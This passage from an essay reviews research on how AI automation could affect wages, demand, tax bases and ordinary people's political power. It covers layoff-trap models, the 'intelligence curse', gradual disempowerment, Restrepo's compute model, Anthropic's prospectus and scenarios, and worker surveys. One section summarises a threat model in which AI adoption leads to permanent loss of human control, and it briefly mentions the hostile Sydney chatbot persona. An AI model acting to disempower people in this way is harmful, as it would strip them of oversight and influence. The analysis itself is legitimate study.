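Policymakers disagree along similar lines. Kevin Warsh, then Donald Trump's nominee to lead the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, argued that productivity gains from AI would allow lower interest rates without inflation, according to Axios' *The AI doom-and-gloom scenario captivating Wall Street* (2026). But Lisa Cook, one of the bank's governors, said that the usual ways of boosting demand might not reduce unemployment caused by AI without also raising inflation, according to a Bloomberg report relayed in MishTalk's *Fed’s Lisa Cook Warns Fed Might Not Be Able to Counter AI*.

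The economist Paul Krugman pointed out in *No, AI Doesn’t Justify Lower Interest Rates* that companies are already spending enormous sums on AI equipment, while the productivity gains are still speculative. This counts against both Warsh's argument and the layoff trap. As long as the spending continues, it supports demand whatever happens to wages, so a shortage of customers is more likely after the spending slows down.

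### Workers who cannot borrow

*Inefficient Automation* (Beraja and Zorzi, 2022) identifies a reason for excessive automation that is unrelated to lost customers. In its model, displaced workers take a long time to move into new work and can borrow only a limited amount in the meantime.

Suppose automation costs a worker $10,000 this year but makes the economy productive enough to raise her pay by $12,000 a few years later. She might come out ahead if she could borrow against the later income. Otherwise, she has to cut back on rent or food now, and the later gain may not make up for it. Her former employer compares present costs with future returns at the market interest rate, which doesn't reflect how badly she needs the money this year. Firms therefore automate sooner and faster than they would if they had to give her losses as much weight as she does.

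Earlier economists justified taxes on automation mainly as a way to redistribute income. Beraja and Zorzi showed that slowing automation can make the economy more efficient even if the government has no wish to redistribute. In a version of their model with realistic numbers, they found that the best speed of automation was considerably lower than the speed firms choose, and that slowing down raised welfare by 4%. The gains were still important when the government also provided generous social insurance.

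This inefficiency could arise even with only one employer, whereas the layoff trap requires competition. Its harm is temporary, because it falls on people who are moving from one kind of work to another. If AI left them no work to move to, the later gain would never arrive, and the problem would no longer be how fast automation happens.

### Two possible outcomes

*The Reverse Big Push* (Banerjee and Wang, 2026) describes a local service economy in which a firm's best choice depends on what its rivals do, whereas in the layoff trap a firm automates regardless. In the model, a business such as a law office or design studio can rent AI by the amount it uses and stop paying when it has no orders, but it has to pay its staff every month. Keeping staff is therefore worthwhile only if the firm has enough customers. Banerjee and Wang also assume that a firm with a human team earns more from each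 extra customer, perhaps because people can tailor the service and check the work.

Suppose, using their central numbers, that a firm's team costs $100 and AI would let the firm dismiss 37.5% of the team, saving $37.50. Keeping the whole team earns the firm an extra 15 cents for every dollar of local demand. If all the other firms keep their teams, local demand is $261 per firm, so keeping the team earns an extra $39.15 and is the better choice. If all the others automate, their former workers spend less and demand falls to about $238. Keeping the team then earns only $35.72 extra, so automating is the better choice. Either outcome therefore sustains itself, and keeping the team is the better choice only when more than about 52% of firms keep theirs.

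Firms reorganise at different times, so each must guess what the others will do before its own next chance to change. From the same starting point, firms may bring about a wave of layoffs if they expect one, or rebuild their teams if they expect recovery. Banerjee and Wang find that when both outcomes are possible, the local economy is better off with the human teams.

However, both outcomes are possible only within a narrow range. With the central numbers, firms keep their teams if AI would displace less than 35.9% of each team and automate if it would displace more than 39.2%, and either outcome can last in between. If wages fall when jobs are scarce, teams become cheaper to rebuild, and in one of the paper's examples the range shrinks from 3.3 percentage points to 1.2. It shrinks further if displaced workers soon find other local jobs. Banerjee and Wang present these numbers as an illustration,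 not an estimate. The result also depends on the human team's advantage with extra customers, because without it firms have no reason to rebuild when demand is high.

### Firms that stop partway

All these models leave open how far an individual firm would want to automate. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026) argues that a firm will often stop well before it has replaced everyone, because each improvement in an AI system's accuracy costs more than the last. Developers improve a system by adding data, computing power and size, and going from good to nearly perfect can cost many times as much as getting to good. The firm does best to stop when the next gain in accuracy would cost more than the labour it saves, and to have people handle the cases where the system's output is uncertain. In radiology, for example, software might separate normal scans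 from abnormal ones, or produce a short list of possible findings, and leave the diagnosis to a doctor.

Li and colleagues tested the idea on computer vision, software that interprets images. They identified 420 tasks in 263 occupations that it could affect, and surveyed workers and other experts about how accurate it would need to be for each task. For firms that build their own systems, it was worthwhile to automate work that accounts for about 11% of the pay for these tasks, and most of the saving came from partial automation.

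The 11% figure assumes that each firm pays for its own system. When one supplier serves every firm that performs a task, the development cost per customer becomes small, and much more automation becomes profitable. Firms that adopt such a system typically leave only a small part of the task to people. AI companies increasingly sell general systems this way, so the shared case may be more realistic. Li and colleagues also hold wages, output and the set of tasks fixed, so they cannot estimate how many jobs new work or lower prices would add.

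Partial automation can still be excessive. The ten firms in the layoff trap each minimise their own costs, and they also stop partway, at 66.5% automation, because integration gets harder. Li and colleagues explain why a firm would stop, but they do not examine whether its decision harms anyone else.

### What to measure

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's model uses no data, but it shows that sensible managers might destroy their own market. This refutes one reply to critics of automation, that such managers never would. Whether managers are doing so depends on quantities that the model takes as given. The most important is the share of lost income that displaced workers recover, which the earlier example set at 30%. The next table varies only that share.

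| Share of lost income recovered | Tasks that ten firms automate | Tasks they would automate to maximise joint profit |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 65% | 20% |
| 30% | 66.5% | 35% |
| 80% | 69% | 60% |
| 100% | 70% | 70% |
| 120% | 71% | 80% |

If displaced workers move into better-paid jobs, the externality changes sign and competing firms automate too little. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas accept this but think such moves are unlikely, because workers displaced in the past have suffered large and lasting earnings losses. Those losses are good evidence about displaced workers but weaker evidence about total spending, which also depends on the wages of people who take newly created jobs.

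The amount firms automate barely changes from row to row, while the joint optimum ranges from 20% to 80%. Even an exact measure of how much firms had automated would therefore not show whether it was too much. Researchers would also have to track displaced workers' incomes and find out where the lost spending went.

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas suggest looking for falling profits alongside mass layoffs, starting with customer support, software services and the back offices of financial firms. They concede that this would require larger layoffs than any so far, and describe their result as a vulnerability rather than a crisis already under way. Falling profits could also have another cause. When rivals all buy the same software and cut their prices, early adopters' profits shrink too, even if there is no shortage of customers. To tell the two causes apart, a researcher would need to know whether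 customers were buying more at the lower prices or had less money to spend.

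## Political argument: what happens to people whose labour is not needed?

When a clerk loses her job, local shops lose a customer, and the layoff-trap model includes that loss. But she also paid taxes and could threaten to strike. Several writers argue that ordinary people have political influence largely because governments and companies need their taxes and labour. These writers expect people to lose that influence if AI takes over the work.

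### The intelligence curse

Drago and Laine (2025) argue in *The Intelligence Curse* that governments and large companies look after people because people bring in revenue and can remove their rulers by voting or revolting. Most rich countries tax many kinds of work, so a government that pays for schools, roads and honest courts gets some of the money back when its citizens earn more. Companies have a similar motive. Technology firms that needed scarce programmers offered them high salaries, shares and even free laundry.

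The next premise is that AI will supply the revenue instead. Drago and Laine are writing about AGI that can do people's jobs better and more cheaply, which they compare to oil. It takes enormous capital to develop, a few organisations will probably control it, and those organisations can earn money from it without employing many people. Governments would then rely on taxes from AI companies and the firms that use their systems. Drago and Laine suggest watching tax figures for signs of this shift. In 2022, corporate taxes made up 11.5% of government revenue in the average member country of the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies, while Saudi Arabia gets about 75% of its revenue from oil.

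Drago and Laine conclude that governments and companies will stop investing in people, because the investment will no longer pay. Some critics reply that parents will always want human teachers. Drago and Laine accept that parents might, but ask who would pay the teachers, since the government would gain nothing from an educated workforce and the parents would have no wages. They also expect AI to have a stronger effect than oil, because an oil state still needs people to staff its army and ministries, and its rulers have a reason to develop other industries before the oil runs out.

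The owners of AI might not need ordinary customers either. Drago and Laine think companies, governments and the very rich could trade with one another and spend the proceeds on their own projects, such as colonising Mars. An owner who sold only to other owners would lose no sales by dismissing workers, so the layoff trap would not apply.

The conclusion does not yet follow, because the second reason for looking after people remains. An unemployed voter brings in no revenue, but she can still help vote the government out. Drago and Laine reply that people without money struggle to make demands, and that governments with AI surveillance and autonomous weapons could detect opposition early and defeat a revolt. This is a serious worry in a dictatorship, but it does not explain how a governing party in a working democracy could close the schools and win the next election. The party would first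 have to weaken the elections, and the argument needs a reason to expect that it could.

### What happened in states that live on oil

Drago and Laine's main evidence is the resource curse, the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to grow more slowly and have more poverty than countries with more varied economies. Many researchers have also linked such wealth to dictatorship. The proposed explanation is that a rentier state, which gets its income from a resource rather than from taxes, can ignore its citizens.

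Yet such states treat their people very differently. Drago and Laine quote a comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. An autocrat ruled each country from the 1970s, and each earned slightly more than $8,000 per person from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog think autocrats build welfare states when they face a credible threat of revolt, as Oman's ruler did. Drago and Laine are not reassured, because a ruler who has bought off his people can return to repression, and AI may remove the threat that made him generous.

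Norway's government gets about 30% of its revenue from oil and puts the oil income into a public fund worth more than $1.7 trillion, or over $300,000 per person. The Democratic Republic of Congo's government gets about a third of its revenue from mining, and nearly three quarters of the country's people lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024. A government's dependence on resource income is therefore, by itself, a poor predictor of how well it will serve its people. When Norway found oil, it already had a stable democracy, a competent bureaucracy, working courts and a critical press, according to the Norwegian economist Steinar Holden, whom Drago and Laine cite.

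van der Ploeg (2011), in *Natural Resources*, names Botswana alongside Norway as a success. Botswana was far poorer than Norway when it began to mine diamonds, so a country does not need to be rich already to escape the curse. Drago and Laine warn against relying on such cases, because few countries are as well governed as Norway and, by their account, freedom declined worldwide for 19 years in a row up to 2024. Still, many of the countries where AI might soon supply much of the revenue already have elections and courts, which Equatorial Guinea's ruler never had to overcome.

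Researchers also disagree about whether resources cause bad government. A country with a powerful royal family might have been undemocratic even without oil. Causation may also run the other way, because war and corruption can drive out other industries and leave a country with little except its oil. Christa Brunnschweiler and Erwin Bulte argued that it does, as NYU DRI's *An oil purse is a curse, of course?* (2010) recounts.

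Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, tried to avoid these problems by comparing each country with its own past, which removes the influence of anything about the country that stays the same, such as its geography. Using data from 1800 to 2006, they found no sign that depending on oil and minerals undermines democracy. Many versions of their analysis even pointed to "a resource blessing", as a Council on Foreign Relations post noted.

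In a 2014 reply, Andersen and Ross reanalysed the same data by period. They accepted that Haber and Menaldo might be right about the years before the 1970s, but found a pronounced resource curse from about 1980. Foreign companies used to take much of the income from oil in developing countries. Governments there captured that income during the 1970s, and Andersen and Ross argue that oil wealth began to hinder democracy only then. This fits the rentier explanation, since oil income cannot free a government from relying on taxpayers while foreign companies keep it.

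Andersen and Ross found, however, that oil helps autocracies survive. This does not show that established democracies would collapse if they found a similar source of income. Drago and Laine themselves cite a study by Tania Masi and Roberto Ricciuti in which most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not.

In a study of 62 developing countries between 1995 and 2015, Masi and colleagues found that resources concentrated in a few places went with a weaker ability to collect taxes, while resources spread over a wide area did not. The link also depended on whether political institutions limited the power of the executive. If AI behaves like oil, this suggests people would be safer where many organisations own AI systems and where courts and parliaments can restrain the government. The analogy therefore supports Drago and Laine's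 fears about autocracies much better than their fears about Norway.

### Gradual disempowerment

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue more broadly, with oil states as one example, that people influence large institutions in two ways. People do this deliberately when they vote, strike or boycott a company. They also do it without intending to, because institutions that need people have to keep them alive, trained and reasonably cooperative. Kulveit and colleagues think this second influence may matter more, and that it is easy to overlook because it has always been there.

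People do most of the work and most of the buying. About 60% of US output pays for labour, and consumer spending equals about 70% of output. Farmers and baristas provide coffee because customers have money, and customers mostly have money because they work. If AI did the work, wages would no longer supply most of that money, and businesses would produce for whoever did have money. People might still grow richer while their share of the economy shrank. In a worse case, AI-run businesses would outbid people for land and energy, and some people could no longer afford necessities even though the economy looked prosperous.

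Governments need people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. A soldier can refuse to fire on a crowd, and a government that mistreats the families its soldiers come from risks losing the army's support. Automated police and weapons would remove both restraints. Kulveit and colleagues think the economic need for educated citizens helped turn South Korea and Taiwan from autocracies into democracies over about two generations. A government that relied on AI for skilled work would not face that pressure.

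Kulveit and colleagues extend the argument to culture, by which they mean beliefs and habits as well as art. Ideas have so far needed people to spread them, and an idea that ruined the communities that held it tended to disappear with them. AI systems that write for one another could spread ideas that do people no good. The paper's example is Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, the posts became training data, and other companies' models can now imitate it after a few lines of prompting. But people spread those conversations because they found them interesting, so Sydney is weak evidence that culture can develop independently of human tastes.

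A government might be able to repair the economic damage by taxing AI companies and paying everyone an income. Kulveit and colleagues warn that this could leave citizens dependent on the government for their living, while the government no longer depended on their work or taxes. Companies that profit from automation could also use the money to gain political influence through lobbying and advertising, as the tobacco industry did for decades. But governments in many countries did eventually tax and restrict cigarettes, so companies that grow rich from a harmful product do not always defeat voters and courts. Kulveit and colleagues would answer that the country still needed those voters' work.

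Only part of this argument depends on profit. Companies adopt AI because a rival that automates can undercut them. Governments adopt it to keep up with other governments and to save on administration, and individuals may choose an AI companion because they enjoy its company. A charity competing for donations would face some of the same pressure as a company competing for customers. Kulveit and colleagues say these choices could lead to permanent loss of human control, perhaps extinction. They do not estimate how likely this is and explicitly do not assume that anyone plans it.

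### Wages without bargaining power

Drago and Laine expect most people to lose their wages, but an economic model suggests that people could still earn wages while losing their importance. In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) defines AGI as the ability to do all economically valuable work with enough computing power, or compute, and assumes that the supply of compute keeps growing. Wages do not fall to zero in his model, because compute is always scarce. A person who does a job frees the compute that would otherwise have done it, and competition sets her wage at the value of what that compute could produce elsewhere.

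In a simplified version with one kind of worker and all work automated, output is

Y = A(Q + cH).

Q is the amount of compute, H is the number of workers, c is the compute needed to replicate one worker, and A is the value each unit of compute produces. Each worker earns A × c, and the labour share is cH/(Q + cH).

Suppose a unit of compute produces $1 a day, replicating a worker takes 100 units, and there are 100 workers. Each worker earns $100 a day. With 10,000 units of compute, the economy produces $20,000 a day and workers receive half of it. If compute grows to 990,000 units, output rises to $1 million a day. Workers still earn $100 each, but their share falls to 1%.

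Restrepo does not expect machines to take every job. He distinguishes bottleneck work, such as producing energy and food, which must expand for the economy to keep growing, from supplementary work, such as crafts or hospitality, which need not. All bottleneck work is eventually automated, though people may still do some of it alongside the machines. Some supplementary work may stay entirely with people, but their pay cannot rise above the cost of the compute that would replace them, because it would then be worth automating the job.

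Restrepo also argues that workers as a group would earn at least as much as they did before AGI. If they earned less, some of them could set up a zone without AI and produce what they used to produce. This would raise total output, which is impossible if the economy is already efficient. He admits that the argument fails if the zone has to compete with AI businesses for land or other finite resources. The total of wages and income from such resources would still rise, but workers who own none of these resources could earn less than before.

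Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, are less confident that workers would gain. They note that Restrepo compares full automation with none, whereas today's workers would start from a partly automated economy, and that wages have historically fallen when machines took over workers' most expert tasks. Owners of AI companies might also gain enough political power to change how pay is set, and workers would then be paid less than their work is worth.

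The fall in the labour share might take a long time. Restrepo cites estimates that the world's computers can perform about 10²¹ operations a second and that a human brain performs between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁸. Even at the lower figure, eight billion brains perform about 80,000 times as many operations as all the computers. If an AI system needed as much compute as a brain to do a person's work, compute would have to grow enormously before most income came from it. But AI systems may need much less for many jobs, so this comparison doesn't show when that would happen. Thompson and colleagues doubt that compute will keep growing as it has, because the price of a given amount of processor performance fell by 48% a year between 1994 and 2004 but only 8% a year between 2008 and 2013.

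The speed of the change also depends on what limits automation. If compute is scarce, Restrepo expects machines to take over gradually while workers move to other tasks. If compute is plentiful and the only obstacle is that nobody knows how to automate a task, a breakthrough can suddenly cut the pay of the people who do that task. Until then, workers with the last skill that machines lack would earn a large premium.

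Politically, wages matter less than what happens when people stop working. Restrepo observes that if half of all workers stopped today, the economy would collapse, whereas in his AGI world "we would not be missed". A worker on $100 a day in that world may live comfortably, so she is not economically obsolete. But a general strike would cut the million-dollar economy's output by only 1%. People could therefore become politically obsolete while everyone still had a job.

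Owning assets could replace some of what people lose. In Restrepo's model, nearly all income goes to whoever owns the compute, so people with a share of it would prosper without wages. That is the reasoning behind proposals to spread ownership. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that ownership is enough to keep power. They cite Beren Millidge's example of the English landed aristocracy, who began the industrial revolution in a strong position and lost power to entrepreneurs. Losing power to a rising class is much milder than destitution, however. More immediately, ownership protects only those who have it, and a clerk who has lived on her salary cannot buy shares after she loses it.

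People may also value some services because a human provides them. Thompson and colleagues give the example of sport, where human struggle and achievement are much of what spectators pay for. Restrepo doubts that the "human touch" will protect many other jobs. He imagines an AI therapist that knows its patient perfectly and is available at any hour, and asks whether parents would deny a sick child the best diagnosis because a machine made it. He is persuasive about medicine, but faster robots would not replace races between human sprinters. Human services could keep some people in work, provided that customers still had money to spend. But those workers would have little leverage over a government, because it could function without their services.

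### Is the pursuit of growth the cause?

Drago and Laine believe that economic growth has mostly served people well, because a growing economy needed educated and reasonably free citizens. In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026), O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues think that the pursuit of growth already works against human wellbeing. They argue that nobody can expect aligned AI, meaning AI that acts in line with human intentions and values, from an economy that is itself misaligned.

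O'Neill and colleagues write from the perspective of post-growth economics, which rejects rising national output as a goal for wealthy countries. Once people have met their needs, these economists argue, more income adds little to their wellbeing, while more production uses more energy and materials. Markets serve people who can pay, and advertising shapes what those people want. Efficiency does not solve the environmental problem if companies respond to lower costs by producing more, which O'Neill and colleagues call the rebound effect. AI could speed up all of this, and competition rewards AI companies for putting speed and profit ahead of safety. They quote the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who expects the rich to use AI to replace workers and says, "That's not AI's fault, that is the capitalist system".

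O'Neill and colleagues make a stronger argument about companies' incentives than about the goals AI systems will have. They say that developing AGI in a growth-oriented economy would mean training it to pursue exponential growth, perhaps in ways that harm humanity. But a company seeking profit can train a system to summarise insurance files without giving it any goal for national output. They offer no experiment showing that AI systems acquire the economy's goal of growth.

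Workers can also lose their jobs in an economy that isn't growing. Employers there still save on salaries by automating, and there may be fewer new jobs for the people they dismiss. O'Neill and colleagues answer with policies such as shorter working hours and guaranteed jobs, so their case depends on a whole set of institutions as well as slower growth. They are comparing existing economies, whose faults are visible, with one that nobody has built yet.

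### Rivalry between states

A government that took over its AI companies and ended private profit in the industry would still face competition from other governments. Drago and Laine draw on *Anarchy as Architect*, a 2024 paper by MacInnes and colleagues, which argues that states can keep only forms of society that let them survive against rivals. Bronze was scarce, so ancient states could arm only a small elite of chariot-riding warriors, who came to dominate everyone else. Iron later allowed states to equip large armies of ordinary men, and power and wealth became more evenly spread. If AI makes mass armies and skilled workforces unnecessary, competition between states could concentrate power in a few hands again.

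Rivalry between countries could therefore make people politically obsolete even without a profit motive. Kulveit and colleagues agree that countries relying on human soldiers and planners may fall behind those that automate these roles. They add that rulers may prefer AI officials because these would not take bribes or build up power of their own. A ruler with no foreign rivals could prefer AI officials for the same reasons.

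It is less clear that rivalry would force governments to let people go hungry. In the example based on Restrepo's model, total wages were 1% of output, so a government could support everyone without falling far behind a rival. Drago and Laine reply that competition and greed have no natural stopping point, and that people with no power to defend their comfort could lose it. Governments might also agree to limit their competition. Drago and Laine hope that AI will make such agreements easier, but they don't expect this to happen before AI starts replacing workers on a large scale.

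The history of oil is another reason to doubt that ending private profit would be enough. If Andersen and Ross are right, oil became an obstacle to democracy after governments took the income away from private foreign companies, because autocrats then had money that did not depend on their citizens. Norway's government also collects a large oil income, but Norwegians could already vote it out of office. A publicly owned AI industry would probably serve people well in a country like Norway, but in one like Equatorial Guinea it could make the ruler harder to remove.

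## Stated aims: what companies tell investors and what workers say they want

According to the political argument, companies will replace people once machines can do the work. Some evidence of their intentions is public, because companies that sell shares have to tell investors how they hope to make money. Researchers have also asked workers which parts of their jobs they would give to a machine, so what companies want can be compared with what workers want.

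### A market measured in human work

Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models, published the prospectus for its first public sale of shares in October 2026. Companies often tell investors their total addressable market, the revenue they could earn if every possible customer bought from them. Airbnb's 2020 figure, for example, was $3.4 trillion, based on worldwide spending on stays and experiences. Anthropic gave no explicit total, but it wrote that knowledge workers did work worth more than $40 trillion in 2025, according to Hindustan Times' *See How Anthropic Arrived at Its Mind-Boggling $40 Trillion Market Opportunity*. That is about a third of world output, which Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* puts at $118 trillion.

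Readers could easily take this figure as a plan to replace the workers. In August, before the filing, the investor Alex Brunicki told Fortune (2026) that the market for products like Claude is "essentially the labor market for that work output", because Claude can arguably write code from start to finish. Earlier business software made workers more productive but rarely replaced them. Truthdig's *Do Androids Dream of Electric Layoffs?* goes further and argues that Anthropic can become profitable only by displacing an enormous share of the workforce.

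However, in the same passage of the prospectus, Anthropic wrote that AI could make knowledge workers "meaningfully more productive", and described its near-term opportunity as increasing the value of their work. The $40 trillion figure is consistent with AI either helping workers or replacing them. If AI made knowledge workers 10% more productive and they all kept their jobs, they would produce an extra $4 trillion a year, and employers could pay AI companies out of that. If AI instead did 10% of the work in their place, employers could pay AI companies out of the salaries they saved.

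Truthdig cites a Financial Times analysis that found Anthropic would need $600 billion a year in revenue to give investors a 20% return. That is 1.5% of $40 trillion, or 15% of the gain from a 10% rise in productivity. So Anthropic could satisfy its investors without replacing workers, provided customers would pay that much for AI that helps workers.

It would be harder for the industry as a whole. The Economist, which Truthdig also cites, calculated that AI needs to bring in around $3 trillion a year by 2030 to earn a conventional return. That would take three quarters of the same $4 trillion gain and leave customers with little reason to buy. Productivity would have to rise by much more than 10%, or employers would have to save on salaries. The critics' inference is therefore stronger for the industry than for Anthropic alone.

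Making workers more productive can still reduce employment if customers buy little more, as with fertiliser on farms. Anthropic has been less reassuring about the longer term, writing in its June policy framework that AI "may become a general substitute for human labor" if its capabilities keep advancing (Anthropic, 2026). In the prospectus, it warned of economic disruption "greater in magnitude" than earlier technologies caused and committed $200 million to studying the effects with governments, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*.

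Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that Anthropic said little about the risks to everyone else. But companies write a prospectus for people deciding whether to buy shares, so this is weak evidence that Anthropic is indifferent to other people's losses.

A prospectus is better evidence of motive than a speech, since investors can sue a company that misleads them. Anthropic's prospectus shows that the company wants investors to judge its potential by the value of human work, but not how much of that work it expects to take over. Companies about to sell shares also have a reason to make their market look large. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, according to Mint. That is less than 0.1% of what knowledge workers produce in six months.

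### Builders and buyers

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, defines AGI in its 2018 charter as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". By this definition, the company succeeds when it has a machine that could replace most workers. Yet Sam Altman, its chief executive, said in May 2026 that AI tools should augment people.

These two statements are compatible, because the definition concerns what a system can do, while Altman was talking about what people should do with it. But OpenAI's customers decide how to use the system. An employer who buys one that can do a whole job may keep the employee to supervise it or dismiss her.

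An employer's decisions are therefore more direct evidence. The payments company Block laid off a large part of its staff in February 2026, and its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, linked the cuts to AI. The layoffs show that Block was willing to dismiss people, but Dorsey's explanation is only another company statement. A chief executive who has hired too many people has a reason to attribute layoffs to AI, because investors would rather hear about efficiency than about a mistake. To check the explanation, a researcher would need to know what the dismissed staff did and whether software now does it.

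The writer Cory Doctorow, quoted in Truthdig, suggests that some managers will dismiss people because a salesman has persuaded them that AI can do the job when it can't. If he is right, people can lose their jobs because of developers' claims even when those claims are false.

### Anthropic's three scenarios

Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, used a version of the task model to estimate how AI might affect the US economy by 2030. The Anthropic Institute published the paper, though they write that the views are their own. In their model, AI can take over some of the tasks of the roughly 62% of workers in cognitive occupations (management, professional, sales and office jobs). It has no direct effect on the tasks of other workers, such as electricians and construction workers.

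The results depend mainly on how much work AI does, how much of that work it does without a worker, how many new tasks appear, and how easily displaced workers find jobs in other occupations. The table shows the first three assumptions and the results for 2030.

| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Assumptions** | | | |
| Share of the economy's tasks done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
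| Share of these that AI does without a worker | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New tasks for people per 100 automated | 50 | 25 | 0 |
| **Results** | | | |
| National output, compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Pay in cognitive occupations, compared with no AI | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Pay in other occupations, compared with no AI | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Labour share (60% without AI) | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
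| Unemployment (3.8% without AI) | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

In the modest scenario, AI automates 2% of the economy's tasks, and new tasks make up for half of that. In the extreme scenario, it automates 27% and no new tasks appear. Output is about a third higher than it would be without AI, but workers' total income is almost the same because their share of output is 45% instead of 60%. Income from capital rises by 81%. Electricians do very well, partly because Korinek and colleagues leave out rapid advances in robotics.

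Korinek and colleagues assume the direction of technology in this model, so their results can't show whether profit pushes companies towards 50% automation or 90%. They also make AI more powerful and more likely to replace people at the same time, so their three scenarios don't show how much of the harm comes from each. Combining the extreme scenario's capabilities with the modest scenario's 50% automation would be useful, because Acemoglu and colleagues hope that society can have powerful AI without so much replacement. Readers can try such combinations in the online version that Korinek and colleagues provide.

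The paper's scenarios are not aims either. Peter McCrory, an Anthropic economist who co-wrote the paper, told Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026) that the scenarios "are not predetermined" and that people have some choice over which one happens. Anthropic has more choice than most because it decides what its products can do on their own, but McCrory's remark doesn't commit the company to any particular choice. He had also written in July that he saw no significant effect on the US labour market so far, as Fortune (2026) reported.

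Unemployment rises by a tenth of a percentage point in the modest scenario, so Truthdig is wrong to claim that all three scenarios assume millions of people will soon be out of work. Truthdig also quotes the economist Servaas Storm, who asks where the demand for the output would come from if more than one in nine US workers had no job. The same worry underlies the layoff trap, and Korinek and colleagues acknowledge leaving out the effect of layoffs on spending.

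Even so, workers as a group earn 0.5% more in the extreme scenario than they would without AI, so their spending need not collapse. Nearly all the additional income goes to owners of capital, so whether the additional output sells depends on how much they spend and invest. Storm also objects that the scenario requires productivity to grow by more than 9% a year, which he says has never happened.

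*What will our economic future look like?*, Anthropic's plain-language version of the paper, reports that economists who reviewed a draft disagreed about its scenarios. Some saw the extreme scenario as only a thought experiment, while others thought the modest one understated what the data already show. Some reviewers doubted that the occupations most exposed to AI would shrink at all.

In an August 2026 survey, Korinek and colleagues also asked 10,980 US adults what they expected to happen, but not what they wanted. The median respondent expected AI to do about 47% of its work without a person, close to the modest scenario's assumption. But the median respondent also expected displaced workers to need about eight months to find a job in a new occupation, compared with three months for an ordinary job search.

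### What workers would hand over

In *Future of Work with AI Agents* (2025), Yijia Shao and colleagues surveyed 1,500 US workers in 104 occupations about what they wanted from AI agents, which are systems that can carry out a series of steps on their own. The survey covered 844 tasks, and workers rated only those from their own occupation. They first considered whether they enjoyed the tasks and whether they feared losing their jobs, then rated how much they would like AI to do each task for them completely. AI experts separately judged whether AI could do the tasks.

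Workers were positive about automating 46% of the tasks, most often because it would free their time for more valuable work. Shao and colleagues also asked how much a person should remain involved, on a five-level scale from AI working alone to human involvement being essential. An equal partnership between worker and AI was the most common preference in 45% of occupations.

Shao and colleagues then compared these wishes with the products of start-ups backed by Y Combinator, a prominent investor in young technology companies. They matched each company to the tasks its product might do. About 41% of the matches involved tasks that workers had relatively little desire to automate.

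This is weak evidence that investors ignore workers. Workers were positive about fewer than half the tasks, so companies choosing tasks at random would have picked unwanted ones roughly half the time. The start-ups did no worse than that, and perhaps slightly better. The comparison also counts matches between start-ups and tasks rather than money invested, and a start-up that works on a task may intend to help people with it rather than replace them.

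A later survey helps explain which tasks workers want to give up. In *Will AI Agents Free Us From Meaningless Work?*, Ghia, Ranjit and colleagues (2026) asked 202 US workers to rate 171 tasks on questions inspired by the anthropologist David Graeber, who argued that many people hold jobs they privately consider worthless. For example, workers said whether a task felt pointless and whether anything important would change if they stopped doing it.

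The more pointless a task seemed, the more workers wanted AI to do it. A one-standard-deviation rise in the pointlessness score was associated with a 0.39-point rise, on a five-point scale, in the wish to hand the task over. Processing loan applications scored high on pointlessness, while planning fundraising events scored low. An occupation's average would hide differences between its tasks. One nurse, for example, found ordering and interpreting diagnostic tests highly purposeful but saw less meaning in recording patients' vital signs.

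A task can feel pointless to the worker and still matter to others. Patients need accurate records even if nurses get little satisfaction from keeping them. Ghia and colleagues accept this and suggest automating such tasks rather than abolishing them, if AI can do them reliably.

Dull tasks can also be useful to the people who do them. Ghosh, Hassenzahl and Sadeghian (2026), in *AI in the Workplace*, describe a study by Waardenburg of an organisation that automated its simpler customer-service tasks. The remaining work involved more emotional support, which employees found more meaningful, but they were less satisfied because they had lost the easy tasks that used to give them a rest. A survey that rates one task at a time can easily miss this effect.

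### Does AI reach the tasks people like?

Ranjit, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?*, found signs that AI is more likely to affect the tasks workers find meaningful than the ones they find pointless. If the reverse were true, profit-seeking companies might make work better without trying to. The researchers used the same 202 workers and 171 tasks, but estimated which tasks AI was likely to affect, using an index that matches AI patents to task descriptions.

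The researchers wanted to cover far more tasks than their workers could rate, so they had GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, rate 10,131 tasks as if it were a worker in each occupation. They then compared only computer-based tasks, of which 3,179 were likely to be exposed to AI and 2,349 were less likely. The more exposed tasks scored higher on creativity, happiness and freedom to decide how to do the work. The less exposed tasks depended more on recognising emotions, meeting people in person and building relationships.

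The model's ratings deserve some caution. Ranjit and colleagues checked them by adding GPT-4o to each task's human raters, which raised a standard measure of agreement from 0.63 to 0.74, where 1 would be perfect. When they shuffled the model's ratings among the tasks, agreement still rose by 0.079, compared with 0.108 for the unshuffled ratings. Nearly three quarters of the improvement therefore came from adding another set of numbers, even if they were unrelated to the task. The remainder was statistically significant, so the model's ratings did reflect something about how workers see their tasks.

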